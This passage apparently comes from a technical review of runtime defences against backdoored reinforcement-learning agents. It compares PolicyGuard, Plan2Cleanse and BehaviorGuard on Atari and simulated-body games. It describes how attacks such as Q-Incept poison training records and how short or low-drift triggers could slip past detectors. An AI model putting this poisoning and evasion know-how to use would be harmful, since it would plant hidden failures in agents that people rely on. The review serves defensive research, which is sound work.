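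Detection was best with more than 64 borrowed futures. With 64 futures at step 50, the network has to process 9,600 borrowed steps for one decision, although it can handle the futures in parallel. The 200-step limit could also be a problem in longer games, because the defender would have no stored futures after step 200 and would presumably have to restart the window.

### What the variance theorems establish

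Guo and Huang's first theoretical argument uses a bound from Lederer and colleagues. For a kernel that equals 1 at zero distance, the bound is

σ²(x) ≤ (n(4Lρ − L²ρ²) + σₙ²) / (n(1 + 2Lρ) + σₙ²),

where n is the number of training inputs within a distance ρ of x, and L limits how fast the kernel can change. If Lρ = 0.01 and σₙ² = 0.1, ten nearby examples bring the limit down from 1 to 0.048. A clean step that resembles many earlier ones should therefore get a low score.

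The bound does not show that a triggered step gets a high score. With no nearby examples, the upper limit is 1, the maximum variance for any input, so the true variance could be 0.9 or 0.05. The bound is also for an exact Gaussian process that uses all the data, whereas PolicyGuard uses a fixed number of inducing points, and collecting more episodes does not remove the uncertainty in the gaps between them.

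Another theorem states that triggered steps score higher than clean ones on average. It assumes that the encoder places triggered steps farther from the nearest inducing point than clean steps, and this assumption already covers most of what a defender would want to know. The proof then treats triggered steps as farther from every inducing point and infers that their variance must be higher, but a small example shows that this inference is wrong.

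A triggered step can have lower variance than a clean step even when it is farther from every inducing point. Suppose two inducing points are at (0, 0) and (0.2, 0), with ℓ = 1 and no uncertainty about their outputs. A clean step at (0.1, 1) is about 1.0 from both points and has a variance of 0.63. A triggered step at (−1.1, 0) is 1.1 from one point and 1.3 from the other, but its variance is 0.42. This happens because two nearby points also provide information about how the output changes along the line through them, so extrapolation is less uncertain along that line than away from it.

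The assumption about distances can fail too. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) also studies models that apply a Gaussian process to features learned by a neural network. Training can give unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones, so they get a low variance. The researchers trained models to classify photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested whether the variance could distinguish these photographs from pictures of house numbers. One model classified 93.6% of the photographs correctly, but its variance detected the house numbers no better than chance (AUROC 0.498). A version with a constraint that roughly preserves distances reached an AUROC of 0.959, although it also used a different network.

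Guo and Huang do not describe such a constraint in PolicyGuard. If a corner of the screen never changes in clean play, nothing trains the encoder to respond to a patch there, so detection may depend largely on the agent's odd actions. In the games they tested, however, a plot of the learned features shows triggered steps apart from both clean steps and inducing points. The assumption therefore seems to hold in those games, but a defender cannot check it for an unknown trigger.

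### STRIP as a comparison

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the main competing method for observation triggers, comes from image classification. It blends each incoming image with many clean images and checks how much the classifier's output varies. An ordinary picture of an 8 gets different labels when blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0. If the picture carries a trigger for the label 7, the classifier labels every blend 7 because the trigger overrides the rest of the image.

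STRIP measures this with *entropy*, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the possible answers. For an agent with four actions, equal probabilities give 2 bits, while 97% on one action and 1% on each of the others gives 0.24 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the input if the average is unusually low compared with clean inputs. When Gao and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall.

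The method suits TrojDRL's patch, which is meant to produce the same action whatever else is on the screen. It should work much less well when the trigger is a missing brick, because blending in a frame that contains the brick partly fills the gap. Gao and colleagues also exclude triggers that work only on certain kinds of image, which would be similar to backdoors that work only in certain game states.

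### Results on seven games

Guo and Huang tested TrojDRL's patch in three Atari games and BACKDOORL's opponent triggers in four contests between simulated bodies. The table gives the AUROC for individual steps. SHINE needs the complete episode, and STRIP needs the agent's action scores. In a *hard-coded* backdoor, the attacker leaves the normal policy untouched and adds a separate failing policy and a rule that switches to it when the trigger appears.

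| Game | STRIP, learned | SHINE, learned | PolicyGuard, learned | STRIP, hard-coded | SHINE, hard-coded | PolicyGuard, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.879 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.475 | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| Breakout | 0.904 | 0.817 | 0.869 | 0.489 | 0.821 | 0.878 |
| Space Invaders | 0.917 | 0.829 | 0.842 | 0.482 | 0.841 | 0.864 |
| **Observation triggers, average** | 0.900 | 0.819 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.826 | 0.868 |
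| Ant race | – | 0.781 | 0.766 | – | 0.803 | 0.827 |
| Humanoid race | – | 0.789 | 0.895 | – | 0.796 | 0.904 |
| You Shall Not Pass | – | 0.802 | 0.896 | – | 0.816 | 0.901 |
| Sumo | – | 0.816 | 0.881 | – | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| **Opponent triggers, average** | – | 0.796 | 0.859 | – | 0.810 | 0.878 |

STRIP detects learned observation triggers better than PolicyGuard if the defender can obtain action scores. PolicyGuard has the advantage of also working on opponent triggers, and it does so before the episode ends. SHINE outperformed PolicyGuard only on the learned backdoor in the ant race.

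To test early detection, Guo and Huang scored only the first four steps after the backdoor became active. They chose this window because the agents usually needed at least seven harmful steps to fail in Atari and ten in the other games, so an alarm within it could leave time for a fallback.

Two features of the test make the scores harder to interpret. The clean steps appear to come from separate policies without backdoors, so part of the difference in scores could reflect how each policy normally plays. The clean and triggered steps may also come from different points in the game. The trigger had a 20% chance of starting at each step, so about 99% of triggers would have started by step 20, while clean steps drawn at random from 200-step episodes would mostly come later. This could have helped or hurt the detector, since the opening of a game is often its most familiar part. Comparing clean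 and triggered steps from the same policy at similar times would control for both differences.

The results on hard-coded backdoors ease the first concern. Before the trigger appears, an agent with a hard-coded backdoor plays exactly like the clean policy it contains, yet PolicyGuard detected these backdoors slightly better than learned ones.

STRIP fell to chance on hard-coded backdoors, perhaps because its blending changes the trigger's pixels, so a rule that looks for an exact match no longer fires and the clean policy handles every blend. This seems likelier than Guo and Huang's explanation, which is that hard-coded backdoors involve no learning and so defeat methods that depend on gradients or optimization. STRIP uses neither. Learned backdoors tolerate blending better, and Gao and colleagues found that an image trigger still worked at 90% transparency. STRIP might therefore do better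 than chance against a hard-coded rule that accepts faint triggers.

Hard-coding is a realistic threat when the user can access the agent only through an interface, because a user with the full program could find the added policy by reading the code.

### Newer attacks, noise and speed

Guo and Huang also tested PolicyGuard on Q-Incept. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato explain in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that earlier attacks often rely on rewards outside the environment's normal range, which a simple check can catch. Q-Incept keeps the rewards in range. It finds steps in the training records where a good action led to a high return, adds the trigger to the observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns to expect the high return from the target action.

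| Game | AUROC | Detection rate per step | False-positive rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.843 | 75.3% | 10.1% |
| Breakout | 0.864 | 79.6% | 9.7% |

PolicyGuard's AUROC hardly changed, which is good evidence that the detector doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. The false-positive rate is a more serious problem, because it means about 20 false alarms in a clean 200-step episode.

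Performance held up for patches from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels and for opponent triggers lasting 5 to 20 steps. It dropped sharply when random noise in the observations exceeded a magnitude of 0.2, especially in the two games whose observations are body measurements instead of images. All the tests were in simulation, and a robot with noisy sensors could produce many unfamiliar observations even without an attack.

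PolicyGuard was slightly slower than STRIP and about 9% faster than SHINE. It raises an alarm but has no response of its own. Guo and Huang suggest following the alarm with a safe default action or an existing repair method, but they did not test whether either would keep the agent from failing the episode.

### Replanning with a simulator

In Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues address the response directly. The defence uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out many action sequences in a simulator and chooses the first action of the most promising one. Before deployment, a similar search looks for opponent moves or screen regions that make the agent fail, and stores them as danger regions. At runtime, the defence works as follows:

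1. Compare what the agent currently faces with the stored danger regions. If nothing matches, let the policy act normally.
2. If something matches, copy the current state into the simulator and run a fixed number of short simulations. A default policy controls the opponent.
3. In the first simulation, use the policy's own actions. In the others, add small random changes to its actions for the first few steps, then follow the policy unchanged.
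4. Add up the discounted reward in each simulation. Give each possible first action the best total it achieved, and take the action with the highest total.

The policy's own action is always a candidate, so a false match need not harm the agent if the simulator is accurate. However, choosing the action with the highest total favours actions whose scores were raised by chance. If 500 equally good actions each get one score with a random error of standard deviation 1, the chosen action will appear about 3 points better than it is.

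The number of simulated steps, or *horizon*, determines which harms the planner can detect. In Bharti and colleagues' toy problem, going right earns 1 immediately, while going left earns 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.99 and a horizon of two, left scores 0.99 and right scores 1, so the planner would still choose the attacker's action. With a horizon of three, left scores 1.97 and the planner avoids the harm. In Breakout, the horizon has to be long enough to include the ball getting past the paddle.

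The backdoored policy also supplies the candidate actions. For the simulated bodies, the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the planner mostly considers actions close to the one the backdoor chose. If a good action would be very different, the planner may not find it. If the backdoor stays active after the first few steps, the policy may also make every simulation go badly, which would make good and bad first actions harder to tell apart.

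### How well replanning worked

Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies, mobile networks and Atari games. In the table, the clean reference for the humanoid race is a separate agent without a backdoor, while for the Atari games it is the backdoored agent when the trigger is absent. The team ended each Pong episode at the first point and each Breakout episode after at most 550 steps.

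| Task | Clean reference | Triggered, undefended | Triggered, replanned | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid race, win rate | 47.0% | 34.7% | 53.3% | 151% |
| Pong, score | 1.000 | 0.033 | 0.950 | 95% |
| Breakout, score | 22.93 | 16.25 | 20.50 | 64% |

Recovery above 100% in the humanoid race means the planner did more than cancel the backdoor. Looking ahead in a simulator can also improve an ordinary policy, so some of the gain is probably unrelated to the trigger. Adding the same planner to the agent without a backdoor would show how much of the gain comes from planning alone.

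Replanning did less well in the ant race, with a win rate of 31.3%, than in the humanoid race, where it reached 39.7%. PolicyCleanse, a defence that retrains the agent, reached 40.3% in the ant race. In the mobile-network simulator, replanning kept average data rates above 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the clean controller's 12.1, even when the trigger activated the backdoor only rarely.

In Pong, the score with replanning fell as the patch grew, from 0.993 for a 3×3 square to 0.950 for 4×4 and 0.753 for 5×5. In the separate 4×4 tests, the score for a cross was 0.787.

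Projection did slightly better than replanning on both triggered Atari tasks, scoring 0.973 in Pong and 21.46 in Breakout. It lowered the clean Breakout score by about 6%, even though Chen and colleagues calibrated it on only 12,000 clean steps. This weakens the suggestion that too little data caused the 52% loss in the BehaviorGuard comparison, but the loss may be smaller here because the games were shorter and contained fewer patterns of broken bricks. Replanning left clean scores unchanged because nothing matched a danger region.

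### The price of looking ahead

Replanning takes a lot of computation once it is triggered. Each replanned action took 2,000 simulated steps for the humanoid or ant, 1,000 in Pong and 600 in Breakout. The mobile-network controller needed only 50, so its 26-millisecond delay fits easily into a one-second control cycle. At that speed, 2,000 steps would take about a second, long enough that a walking robot could fall while waiting for its next action, and simulating a body is probably slower than simulating this network.

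The simulator must start from the agent's current state and predict both the rewards and the opponent's actions. A game emulator can copy its state exactly, but a robot's simulator must estimate the state from sensors. Chen and colleagues argue that short simulations tolerate moderate errors. Their noise experiments tested the search for triggers, so they do not show how well replanning works with an inaccurate simulator.

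### Combining an alarm with a response

The two defences have nearly opposite requirements. PolicyGuard needs thousands of clean episodes but no simulator during deployment, and it can flag previously unknown triggers. Plan2Cleanse needs no clean data, but it protects the agent only from triggers that match its stored regions, so any other trigger would leave the backdoored policy in control.

| | PolicyGuard | Plan2Cleanse |
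|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 20,000 clean episodes with final rewards | A search for triggers in a simulator |
| Input at runtime | Observations and actions | Observations, opponent moves and a working simulator |
| What makes a step suspicious | High posterior variance | A match with a stored danger region |
| Response | None built in | Replaces the action if simulation finds a better one |

A defender with a simulator could use PolicyGuard's alarm to start the replanning, without having to find the trigger first. The simulator could also supply the clean episodes if it matches the real environment closely enough. Neither paper tests this combination.

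At the error rates measured for Q-Incept in Breakout, the combined system would replan on about 80% of triggered steps and 10% of clean ones. With 600 simulated steps per replan, false alarms would add an average of 58 simulated steps per clean step. That may be acceptable in a game, and it would be much less disruptive than stopping the agent or calling a human at every alarm.

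## Experiments on shifts in the action distribution

BehaviorGuard, which Yu and colleagues presented at IJCAI 2026, also combines detection with a response, but it needs neither a simulator nor a model of the game. At runtime, it uses only the probability that the policy gives to each action. A triggered policy must favour the attacker's action, so its probabilities should move away from their usual values whatever the trigger looks like.

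### Scoring a single step

The defender runs the policy in clean conditions and records the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability of each action k. During deployment, a step with probabilities pₖ gets the *drift score*

½ · Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)².

Suppose the clean mean probabilities for left, right and stay are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the current probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, they are 4, 2.5 and 1.5 standard deviations from their means. The score is ½ × (16 + 6.25 + 2.25) = 12.25. The average score on clean steps is 1.5, half the number of actions, because each squared term averages 1.

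BehaviorGuard treats a step as drifting when its score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean scores. A backdoor that makes the agent act at random may be harder to catch this way. If the backdoor made the three actions equally likely, the score would be only 2.33.

### Scoring a whole run

A separate calculation decides whether to print the "Potential Backdoor Detected" warning:

1. Average the drift scores over the run.
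2. Place a small bell curve on each of the run's scores and add the curves up. The resulting *density* is high where scores cluster and low where they are rare.
3. Compute the *tail statistic*, the share of steps whose density falls below a cutoff. The cutoff is the 5th percentile of the densities in clean play.
4. Express the average and the tail statistic as standard deviations above their clean values, add them, and divide by √2.
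5. Give the warning if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs.

If a run's average is 3 standard deviations above normal and its tail statistic is 1 standard deviation above normal, its combined score is (3 + 1)/√2, or about 2.83. Dividing by √2 keeps the combined score on the same scale as its two parts if they are independent. By design, about one clean run in 20 produces a warning.

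The tail statistic can make an attack harder to detect, because the published algorithm estimates the density from the run under test. If a trigger stays on screen throughout, nearly every step may score about 12.25. Those scores cluster tightly, so their density is high, and the tail statistic falls to around zero even though the whole run is abnormal. The average must then outweigh the tail statistic. Measuring density against clean scores would avoid this problem.

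### Replacing the action

BehaviorGuard responds during the run. Before deployment, the defender stores a reference sequence containing the most common clean action at each time step. If the current step and the four before it are all drifting, BehaviorGuard replaces the policy's action with the stored one with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the agent takes the policy's most probable action. The stored sequence repeats when it runs out.

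The attacker therefore keeps a good deal of control. If a trigger lasts 20 steps and the action distribution drifts at every step, the attacker controls the first four actions and half of the other 16 on average, or about 12 of the 20.

Looking up a stored action takes almost no time. A thousand Atari episodes took 16.2 minutes with the defence and 13.75 without it, an increase of about 18%. Calibration on 1,000 clean episodes took another 18.8 minutes, bringing the total to 35 minutes. *SHINE* (2024), which identifies the trigger and then retrains the policy, took 6.75 hours.

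### Opponents and teammates

In two-agent contests, a backdoored policy can look too regular instead of too erratic. A clean policy's drift scores vary widely in these contests because different opponents call for different responses. In the sumo game, the scores of backdoored policies were abnormally concentrated. Yu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor commits the victim to a fixed strategy.

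The training method could also be responsible. Wang and colleagues trained their victim agents by imitation, which may make a network behave more uniformly than trial and error does, even without a backdoor. Training a network to imitate only clean games would separate the two explanations.

The warning requires a high score, so a policy that is too regular could stay below the threshold. For multi-agent games, BehaviorGuard adds the *density change rate*, the average change in density from one step to the next. The paper's rationale is that activating a backdoor abruptly changes the drift. The measure can also detect excessive regularity, because tightly packed scores produce a taller density peak, and moving on and off a taller peak causes larger changes in density.

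In three competitive games, the addition raised AUROC from between 0.80 and 0.84 to between 0.96 and 0.98. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate rose from about half to about 90%. Win rates under attack also improved, for example from 34.0% to 50.2% in You Shall Not Pass. The improvement in win rates is puzzling because the published algorithm computes the density change rate only after the run ends, too late to affect any action in it.

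In a contest, the defence replaces only the victim's actions. In a cooperative team, one compromised agent can ruin the whole group's coordination, so the defence can replace any member's action when the team alarm sounds. The paper does not specify how to combine the members' counts of drifting steps. When one of three agents has drifted for five steps and the others have not drifted at all, the alarm sounds if the defence uses the maximum count, 5, but not if it uses the average, 1.67.

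### Scores with and without a trigger

The table gives scores for the Atari games and win rates for the rest. QMIX and COMA are two methods for training teams of agents. The trigger for those teams is a particular texture. Each result covers 1,000 episodes.

| Task | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Triggered, undefended | Triggered, defended | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 465.2 | 33.1 | 517.8 | 118% |
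| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 775.1 | 114.1 | 783.2 | 110% |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 1,672.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 | 100% |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 109% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 51.0% | 18.3% | 47.8% | 97% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 36.6% | 121% |
| Ant race | 49.9% | 49.4% | 18.8% | 49.7% | 99% |
| Team trained with QMIX | 99.1% | 98.5% | 21.9% | 96.9% | 97% |
| Team trained with COMA | 95.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 94.2% | 98% |

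The defence did not visibly harm clean play, unlike projection in the same paper. Detection AUROC was above 0.90 in all four Atari games.

In Breakout, with the defence on, the agent scored 517.8 with the trigger and 465.2 without it, a gap of about ten standard errors. This is surprising because a trigger should not help a defended agent, especially when the attacker still chooses about half of its actions.

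Yu and colleagues attribute recovery above 100% to "regularization effects". Always taking the most probable action does not explain it, because that would raise the clean score as well. It might still improve an agent that normally samples actions according to their probabilities, and Yu and colleagues report limited recovery when it is the defence's only change, with the replacement probability set to zero.

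The headline Breakout figure of 517.8 also comes from a more favourable threshold than the paper describes. It uses the 97th percentile, while the stated 95th percentile gives 508.9. The difference is too small to matter much.

### Harder attacks

Two kinds of attack were designed to leave fewer clues for earlier defences. A *reward-constrained* attack, such as Q-Incept, keeps its false rewards within the environment's normal range. Rathbun and colleagues found that older attacks produced rewards from −5 to +6 in the Atari game Q\*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1. A *sequential* attack spreads its trigger over several steps. The one on Atari agents showed a patch in each corner of the screen in turn over four steps, and the backdoor acted only afterwards. In the version for teams of agents, the trigger was a sequence of the agents' actions.

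The table gives the average recovery for each defence.

| Attack | BIRD | *SHINE* | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 88% | 107% | 105% |
| Reward-constrained | 64% | 72% | 109% |
| Sequential, single agent | 74% | 88% | 98% |
| Sequential, team | 82% | 84% | 95% |

The best evidence for the central idea comes from attacks in which rewards looked normal or the trigger was spread over time. BIRD and SHINE, which have to reconstruct the trigger, both did worse on these attacks. BehaviorGuard uses neither rewards nor triggers, and its results barely changed.

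Larger patches made little difference in most games, but in Space Invaders the defended score fell from 783 with a 3×3 patch to 652 with a 5×5 patch, a recovery of 89%. Backdoors that cause random actions did less damage without the defence, and the defence restored clean-level scores against them too.

### When confidence looks like drift

The drift score compares every step with an average over all states, but a good agent's confidence depends on the state. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Pong, where the agent strongly prefers one direction when it is about to miss the ball and has almost no preference while the ball is far away. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) uses the same property to define critical states, in which a policy greatly prefers a few actions over the others.

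In the three-action example, a clean agent that rightly puts 0.9 on moving left also scores 12.25. If more than 5% of clean steps are like this, the threshold is at least 12.25, and a triggered step with the same probabilities goes undetected. If such steps are rarer, the defence treats a correct, urgent action as drift. Requiring five drifting steps in a row prevents this error only when urgent moments last fewer than five steps.

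For some agents, the score cannot distinguish triggered steps from clean ones. Suppose a clean agent always puts a probability of 1 on a single action, and chooses left, right and stay equally often. Each action's probability then has a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so every clean step scores exactly 1.5. A triggered step also scores 1.5, whichever action the attacker wants. The high AUROC on Atari suggests that the tested agents were usually less decisive, but a defender should check their own agent before relying on the method.

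A fairer comparison would use the same state without the trigger. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) approximates this by predicting the current frame from earlier ones. The detector raises an alarm if the policy's action probabilities on the real frame differ too much from those on the predicted frame. In an urgent moment, the policy should be confident on both frames, so confidence alone should not raise an alarm.

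*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) tested the method on Pong agents facing small, deliberately misleading changes to the screen. The method restored a perfect score of 21 against one attack, but agents still scored about −20 or worse against two others. None of the agents had a backdoor, and a patch that stays on screen could contaminate the frames the method uses for prediction.

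### An action for the time, not the situation

The stored reference actions have a similar flaw, because BehaviorGuard looks them up by time step rather than by state. Suppose that at step 300 of Breakout the correct action is to move left in 40% of clean episodes, move right in 35% and stay still in 25%. The stored action would be to move left, which is wrong in 60% of clean episodes.

Atari games can hide this weakness. The original Atari simulator is deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence of actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested an algorithm that works this way, called the Brute, and then made the simulator repeat the previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one.

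| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, random repeats | Learned policy (DQN), deterministic | Learned policy (DQN), random repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The memorized sequences failed, while the policies that respond to the screen were unaffected. Reference actions could fail in the same way. Even without added randomness, the attacker's first four actions may have moved the paddle away from where it must be for the stored sequence to work.

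It is therefore unclear why replacement works so well. It may work just by interrupting the attacker's control, since Kiourti and colleagues found that triggered agents choose the target action 99% to 100% of the time. This is compatible with the paper's tuning, in which raising the replacement probability above 0.5 brought little further benefit, although it should help if the stored actions were usually right. Replacing actions with random ones, or with a constant one, would show whether the stored sequence contributes anything.

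Action replacement is useful as a fallback because it keeps the agent running without a human or a second controller. It would be safer if the replacement fitted the current state. The visual-foresight defence fits it to the state by taking the action the policy prefers on the predicted frame.

Another option is to suspend the game when the detector raises an alarm, as *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* suggests. The paper reports that this cut the Pong agent's losing rate from 100% to zero, counting every suspended game as not lost. Suspension suits a game, but a walking robot could fall over if it stopped mid-step.

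### Triggers shorter than five steps

A trigger that affects four steps or fewer never causes a replacement, but in Breakout the last few steps before a paddle hit can decide whether the agent reaches the ball. Lin and colleagues found that, across five Atari games, misleading an ordinary agent only at critical moments reduced its reward as much as misleading it at every step, with a quarter as many interventions.

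The wait matters less when a brief trigger starts a long response. In BACKDOORL, the policies trained to lose quickly still took an average of 40 steps to lose in sumo and 223 in the ant race. TrojDRL's patch also leaves time for detection if it stays on screen, since triggered Breakout agents lasted 20 steps or more on average.

An intermediate window worked best in the paper's tests, because a short one caused premature corrections and a long one didn't prevent the damage.

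Five steps is quick compared with an earlier detector, AD³, from *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, which ignored the first 400 steps in Pong while its action statistics settled. AD³ doesn't need action probabilities. It records how often each action follows each other action and compares these frequencies with those from clean play. In Pong, it made no errors against five perturbation attacks.

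In Breakout, some attacked episodes ended after only 112 steps. AD³ started checking after 60 steps. In the worst case, only 20% of its alarms were correct, and it caught only 20% of attacks. Its designers concede that less frequent attacks could evade it.

### Drift without a trigger

Yu and colleagues also claim that a backdoored policy's action probabilities shift even when no trigger is present. If so, the shift could help a buyer decide to reject a downloaded policy, but an operator cannot use it to detect an attack in progress.

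The two uses need different amounts of data. Suppose a backdoor raises the average probability of moving left from 0.50 to 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across steps. On one step, the shift is half a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Over 1,000 independent steps, the average has a standard error of about 0.003, so the shift is easy to detect.

Detecting the shift also requires a clean policy for comparison. A baseline calibrated on the downloaded policy's own trigger-free behaviour would already include the shift. A separately trained clean policy might differ from the downloaded one just as much for harmless reasons.

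The paper is also inconsistent on this point, since it elsewhere describes a backdoored policy as indistinguishable from a clean one on benign inputs. The clean scores suggest that any drift without the trigger is small. If the drift regularly crossed the threshold, the defence would often have replaced good actions.

### Changing conditions and continuous actions

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BehaviorGuard depends on its clean baseline and a simple correction. New opponents or an updated policy may require recalibration. They leave this problem, and defense against attackers who deliberately keep drift low, to future work.

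The paper's statements about continuous actions conflict. The drift score needs a probability for each of a set of separate actions, as in Atari. A simulated humanoid has 17 joints, and its policy normally chooses each joint's movement from a continuous range. The paper describes its competitive games as a continuous-action setting and reports near-complete recovery in them, but its conclusion lists continuous-action policies as future work. It does not explain how the score was adapted to continuous actions.

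It is even harder to see how replacing actions would work for these bodies, because a movement stored for step 50 would have to suit a humanoid that might be upright, leaning or already falling at that point in the current match. The win rates in You Shall Not Pass and sumo therefore need independent replication more than the Atari scores do, ideally with the conversion to discrete actions explained.

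## What false alarms cost over a long deployment

Researchers test a detector on a few thousand episodes, but an operator may run it for millions, nearly all of them clean. Published error rates are hard to judge without working out their consequences over a deployment that long. The calculations below, which do not come from the papers, apply published rates to invented trigger frequencies and costs.

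### How many alarms are real

Vyas and colleagues' activation detector flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones. If one episode in 1,000 is triggered, then out of 100,000 episodes the detector would flag 92 of the 100 triggered ones and 2,997 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 3% of those 3,089 alarms would be real.

If a share q of episodes is triggered, d is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of real alarms is

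qd / (qd + (1 − q)f).

An alarm still raises the probability that an episode contains a trigger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 34. Without an alarm, the probability is 1 in 12,000.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% with no loss of detection. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 3,000 clean episodes without a single alarm, because a detector that raises no alarm in n clean episodes could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Fu and colleagues' robot detector flagged none of 2,000 clean episodes, so its true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. At that rate, and with one triggered episode in 1,000, 60% of its alarms would be false.

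When detectors judge single steps, a much larger share of their alarms are false. At the error rates that Guo and Huang measured for PolicyGuard against Q-Incept in Breakout, a clean 200-step episode produces about 20 false alarms. If one episode in 1,000 contains 20 triggered steps, 1,000 episodes would produce about 16 real alarms and 19,400 false ones.

Faster controllers get more false alarms. The residual alarm that Uddin and colleagues tested flags about one clean window in 100, so a controller that acts every 10 milliseconds would get about one false alarm a second, or 86,400 a day. Even at the slowest cycle of one second, it would get 864 a day.

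At the faster speed, limiting false alerts to one a day would require a threshold that only one clean window in 8.64 million exceeds. Uddin and colleagues set theirs from 2,048 windows, far too few to estimate such a threshold. Several days of clean telemetry might be enough. Their wrapper projects every window, whether or not the window raises an alert, so false alerts waste attention but do not interrupt the agent.

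### Alarms that come in runs

BehaviorGuard overrides an action only after five steps in a row exceed its drift threshold. Each clean step has a 5% chance of exceeding it. If steps were independent, the probability of five clean steps in a row doing so would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

Neighbouring steps in a game are far from independent. If each exceedance is followed by another with probability 0.8, the probability of five exceedances in a row is 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or about 2%. In a clean game of 2,000 steps, the override would then be active on about 41 steps, in roughly eight spells, and would replace about 20 actions. If steps were independent, it would be active on only one step in every 1,600 games.

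Yu and colleagues do not report how often exceedances occur consecutively in clean episodes. Scores in those episodes hardly fell, so either long runs were rare or the replaced actions did little harm. A defender can measure how often such runs occur by counting runs of five in new clean episodes, without assuming that exceedances are independent.

False alarms can also be easier to manage when they are correlated. If each PolicyGuard alarm is followed by another with probability 0.8, the 20 false alarms in an episode form about four bursts, so an operator who responds once per burst is interrupted about four times. About one clean episode in 100 would have no alarms, compared with fewer than one in a billion if alarms were independent.

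### When a detector pays for itself

A detector can be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false. Suppose that using the fallback costs F, an attack that goes ahead costs A, and the fallback always stops the attack in time. Each correct alarm saves A − F and each false one costs F. The detector breaks even when

qd(A − F) = (1 − q)fF,

which gives a break-even trigger frequency of

q = fF / (fF + d(A − F)).

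With Vyas and colleagues' error rates, a fallback cost of 1 and an attack cost of 100, the detector breaks even when about one episode in 3,000 is triggered. If one in 1,000 is triggered, the detector is worth using. Over 1,000 episodes, the total cost would be 100 without it and about 39 with it (8 from missed attacks, 30 from false alarms and about 1 from correct alarms).

The break-even frequency depends heavily on the fallback. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing a car over to a human operator. If a sudden handover is dangerous enough to carry a penalty of 10 instead of 1, the break-even frequency rises to about one episode in 280. If the penalty is 1 but the handover comes late and prevents only half the damage, the frequency is about one in 1,500.

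PolicyGuard needs a fallback with a small penalty per alarm. If the penalty is 1, false alarms add up to about 20 per episode, so the detector is worth using only when at least one episode in five is attacked, even if it stops every attack. If the fallback is a simulation with a penalty of 0.001, the threshold drops to about one episode in 5,000.

The attacker decides how often the trigger appears, so past experience is a poor guide to q. The formula is more useful for finding the break-even value of q and then judging whether attacks could plausibly be more frequent than that.

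Sanitizing every step produces no alarms, but any loss of clean performance lasts for the whole deployment. In Yu and colleagues' test, projection more than halved the clean Breakout score, so it would improve the average score only if more than 55% of episodes were triggered. The threshold is 53% for Seaquest and 58% for Space Invaders. In Chen and colleagues' test, projection lowered the clean Breakout score by only about 6%, so the threshold is about 21%.

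These comparisons count only game points. Where an attack could wreck a robot, a small permanent loss in performance may be acceptable. If each attack counts as a loss of 100, sanitization that stops every attack at a loss of 0.03 per episode would break even when about one episode in 3,300 is triggered, which is close to the result for the activation detector.

### Adding up evidence

The number of alarms over many episodes can be strong evidence of a trigger, even though a single alarm is weak evidence. Suppose a backdoored policy meets its trigger in 10% of episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, the activation detector would raise about 119 alarms, compared with about 30 for a policy that never meets a trigger. The lower count would typically vary by only about 5 by chance, so the two policies would be easy to tell apart.

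Sequential tests do this accounting as the data arrive. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes the two classic methods. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* tracks how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower boundary. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, detects a change that may begin at any time by adding up deviations from normal and raising an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In the version suited to detecting triggers, the total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long clean period does not hide a later attack.

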